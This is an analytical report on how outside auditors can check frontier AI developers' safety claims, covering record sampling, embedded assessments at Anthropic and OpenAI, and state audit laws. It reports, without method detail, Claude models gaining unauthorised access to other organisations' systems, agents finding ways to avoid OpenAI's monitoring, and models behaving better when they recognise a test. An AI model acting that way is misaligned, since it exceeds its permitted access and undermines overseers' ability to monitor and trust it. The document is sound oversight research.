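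| Testing the control | The control withstood these particular attacks | The company tuned the control to the attacks it expected, or left other models unprotected |

### Documents and certificates

A careful reader can find missing topics, vague verbs and clauses that no longer match the law, but not what the company decided to leave out. In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private wording was less certain. The central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought it was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above 2 "seems plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

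The public sentence wasn't necessarily false, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader would have thought the company was further from 2 than its own figures suggested. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

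Before issuing an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, auditors normally review the organisation's documents, then interview staff and look at some records to see whether people use the management system. By issuing the certificate, they confirm that the organisation had a working management system at the time of the audit, including a process for assessing risks and impacts. They don't confirm that any model is safe, that the organisation accepts only a low level of risk, or that it complies with SB 53 or the EU AI Act.

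A customer can learn more from the certificate's scope and statement of applicability than from the certificate itself. The company proposes the scope, so a developer might certify the product it sells to businesses and leave out the training of its next model. The statement of applicability lists which of the standard's suggested controls the company uses and gives its reasons for leaving out the rest. If a crosswalk row cites the certificate without these documents, a reader can't tell whether the auditors looked at the activity in that row.

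### Records and tests

When assessors sample records, they should choose the cases themselves, because the company could pick the ones that went well. The size of the sample determines how rare a failure they are likely to find. Suppose a company requires two people to approve every access to model weights but skips the second approval 1% of the time. A random sample of 60 access records has a 45% chance of including at least one failure (1 − 0.99^60), and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. Companies release few major models, so assessors should examine every release decision.

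Sampling works only if the list of records is complete. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes searching about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations and finding three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August 2026, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that an automated scan flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

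Preparing the records for an outside reviewer, METR, was enough to expose the omission. The wider search is reassuring, although its second stage relied on the same family of models whose behaviour was in question. An independent reviewer could have a different model, or people, read a random sample of the transcripts Claude cleared.

Even a complete file can be poor evidence. Anthropic concluded that its Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of automating research, partly because the model couldn't easily do the jobs of entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the company's judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. An assessor who sampled records would find that the survey took place. But even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, as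 many as 17% of their colleagues could disagree, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Employees of one company may also share blind spots.

Testing can reveal a control that runs but doesn't work. In the summer of 2026, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR reported in October that the researchers had found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that when the exercise began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. A crosswalk row with the entry "we monitor internal agents" would have been true but wouldn't have revealed either problem. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to those runs for its most capable models.

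Testers can also miss problems if they examine only the final model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final model shortly before release couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. For example, the company's monitors may not cover every use. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual.

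An assessor who tests a model without the software around it could underestimate what customers will be able to do with it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said at a conference in October that better surrounding software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

### One commitment at each level

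OpenAI's promise to hold back a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels is a good example, because the same sentence leads to very different requests:

| Check | What the assessor would ask for | What should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the documents | The limit for each kind of risk, who decides, and whether "deploy" includes use by the company's own staff | "Acceptable" has no definition |
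| Certifying the management system | The release procedure, the training of those who apply it, and the rules for overriding it | A manager with a sales target can overrule the risk team |
| Sampling records | For every model in the past year, the test results, risk estimate, objections and dated approval, with the date on which anyone first used the model | Approval came after staff had started using the model |
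| Testing the control | The same version of the model, with the tools that users will have, for the assessor's own attacks | The assessor's estimate of the remaining risk is above the company's limit |

Suppose the company has a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, and it sets a limit that no more than 1 attack in 1,000 may succeed. It reports that testers made 500 attempts and none succeeded. A filter that let through 6 attacks in 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of producing that result, so the test can't rule out a failure rate six times the limit. The company would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to show with the usual 95% confidence that the filter meets the limit. Even then, the result would hold only if real attackers used methods similar to the testers'.

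The assessor could start with Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Its section on misaligned models divides the argument into eight claims, one of which is that expected harm from known misalignment is low. The report also covers the review before staff use a new model, and its appendix on monitoring lists limitations. An argument divided into claims is easier to test than a crosswalk row, because an assessor can see which conclusion would fail if a particular claim were wrong.

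### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid the auditor

An auditor also needs a reason to report what the records and tests show. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants had to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

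The experiment covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system, and each of the others was randomly assigned an auditor who earned a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some of these plants soon after the audit. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, meaning soot and dust. The engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a false reading raises the least suspicion. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a violating plant as compliant. The plants responded by cutting pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

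The experiment introduced several changes together, so it can't fully separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of central payment and repeat measurements. AI safeguards are also harder to measure than chimney smoke, and two competent teams could attack the same filter and honestly report different results. But auditors in Gujarat became much more accurate when their incentives changed, so their false reports didn't come from a lack of skill or equipment. More technical training for AI auditors would not fix an incentive problem like this one.

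### METR inside Anthropic

Auditors of AI companies don't yet work under rules like Gujarat's. The companies choose who examines them and negotiate the terms. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with that access. EconoTimes reported that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and could use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do.

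Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories of sensitive information that it set in advance. It also decides whether a passage falls into one of those categories, so they limit its power only if it interprets them narrowly, and readers can't check whether it does.

METR also spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

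The public can see that conclusion but little of the evidence for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

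A committee of British MPs then asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company couldn't give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Readers therefore have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR gains less from a flattering result. However, no other expert can repeat the analysis.

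METR had much less access for an earlier review, which covered Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. The reviewers thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

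Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So a check at the lowest level can be useful if the reader is an expert and the documents are frank, though in this case the frank document was private.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. The programme that followed is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations. Their assignments, several of which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes from the companies' announcements, differ considerably:

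| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight during training, tests or internal use | It can't freely publish what employees say |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, in order to monitor and debug training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests missed | The first phase covers that run alone |
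| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception | It can't publish results on models that only OpenAI's staff use |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

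The right to disclose a refusal is valuable because it stops the company from quietly turning missing evidence into a clean result. But the rule weakens interviews, which are often how an auditor learns that actual practice differs from the written procedure. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She also objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

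The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are the most detailed. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also review a large number of past transcripts and OpenAI's safety case documents. OpenAI approves each Transluce employee who takes part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

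The ban on publishing results about unreleased models is the most serious restriction, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal evaluation. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings and can act on them. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but belongs to the organisation under examination, so it can't substitute for a regulator.

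Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the assessors are credible, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's original promise. Both judgements seem right. The difference between the programme and the promise also shows why "independent assessment" is too broad a label for a crosswalk, since it could describe either six weeks with selected tests or a permanent team with access to the company's internal tools.

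*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes grading audits on four AI Assurance Levels, which range from an audit of limited duration to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A short pilot that depends on the company's cooperation would rank near the bottom. If companies reported a level beside each compliance claim, buyers could at least compare the depth of the checks.

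### Money, secrecy and a small profession

Thorough checks are expensive. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Smaller developers couldn't afford this, so a law that required it of everyone would favour the largest companies. The METR study took far fewer resources, about 27 weeks of one person's work, but it covered one question at one company.

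An evaluator's financial ties matter as well. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it probably benefits commercially when they trust the technology. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

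METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says the organization accepts only access and free model use from the companies. But access is valuable too, and a company can withdraw it.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges says METR has too few people, and cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also objects to comparing METR with bank examiners, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

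METR's recent findings don't suggest that Anthropic controls its conclusions. An assessor under the company's control is unlikely to have called the company's risk report far from adequate, or to have disclosed how much evidence the company had redacted. The company's ability to withdraw access is a harder problem, because readers couldn't tell from the published text whether an assessor had softened a report to keep that access. METR discloses its social ties, which helps readers judge the risk, but only a law or a long contract could stop a company from ending an inconvenient assessment.

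While so few people can do this work, some companies will have to share an assessor. METR examines both Anthropic and OpenAI. Earlier in 2026, it assessed them together with Google and Meta, and concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the four companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations but couldn't have made them hard to stop. Using one team makes it possible to compare the companies, but a mistake in the team's method would affect all four assessments.

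### What Illinois and California will add

Illinois will be the first state to require outside audits of large developers, starting in 2028. The auditors will have to check records to see whether a developer followed its framework, but they won't have to test whether the safeguards work. A developer that promised little and did it could pass every year, so the framework's wording matters more than the audit. The developer also hires the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system.

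California is building an AI auditing profession before it makes audits compulsory. The recently signed SB 813 establishes a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety and risk (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Another new law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. A registry can help customers avoid unqualified auditors, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing the most lenient registered auditor. To prevent that, California could assign auditors randomly or pay them centrally, as in Gujarat.

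A report that the Governor released on 18 November 2026 recommends going much further. It proposes that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers, and that independent bodies test models throughout training, development and deployment. It also proposes wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown. These recommendations don't bind anyone yet. A company decides how much to promise, and no audit of those promises can solve that problem, but a public baseline would address it.

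SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, Scott Singer and colleagues describe its logic as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. They see this as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. That is reasonable for a technology that changes so fast, but California has set up company risk management and disclosure before government verification. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that the state needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment.

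The report leaves California to decide how detailed companies' frameworks should be. The state could make later audits easier by, for example, asking for a limit, a date and a responsible person wherever a framework has "as appropriate". The report's list of contributors shows how small the field is. Since working on the report, one writer has joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports.

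### A specification for a checkable crosswalk

A company could make its crosswalk much easier to check without waiting for any of these laws. Each row would need seven entries. The example is invented, and concerns a duty to review a model's risks before releasing it or using it extensively inside the company:

| Entry | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relation type | Equal, superset, subset, intersects or none, with the basis and the reason | Subset, by meaning: the commitment covers public releases but not internal use |
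| Exact text | Both passages in full, with version numbers | The legal clause, beside section 4.2 of framework version 2.1 |
| Evidence | The records and tests that support the claim, and where an assessor can see them | Decision files for all four releases this year; a report on 3,000 attacks on the filter |
| Owner | A named role with the authority to fix a problem | Head of model risk |
| Date | When someone last checked the row, and what would make it out of date | 1 November 2026; check again before the next release |
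| Known gaps | What the company hasn't done or doesn't know | No limit yet for loss of control; staff used one model nine days before its approval |
| Who checked | The person or body, the level of check, who paid, and any limits on access or publication | An outside auditor sampled the records; only the company has tested the filter |

The relation type and exact text let any reader dispute the match. The owner and date would have made it harder for MORSECORP to keep a score that its own consultant had contradicted. The last entry should give a separate answer for each level, because readers who see an auditor's name beside a row could otherwise assume that the auditor had tested a safeguard rather than only read about it.

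Some evidence must stay secret, such as a list of attacks that defeat a filter. The company can still use the row to identify the document, its date and the outsiders who have read it. If the company has redacted part of an assessor's report, it should state in the row whether the missing part affected the conclusion, as METR does in its own reports.

Filling in 40 rows this way would take more work than a table of clause numbers, and testing all of them every year would probably cost too much. A regulator could instead draw a few rows at random after the company has published the crosswalk, and have an assessor it chooses test them. The company wouldn't know in advance which rows it would have to prove. If 5 of the 40 rows were false, a draw of 4 would include at least one false row 43% of the time, and a draw of 8 would include one 69% of the time.
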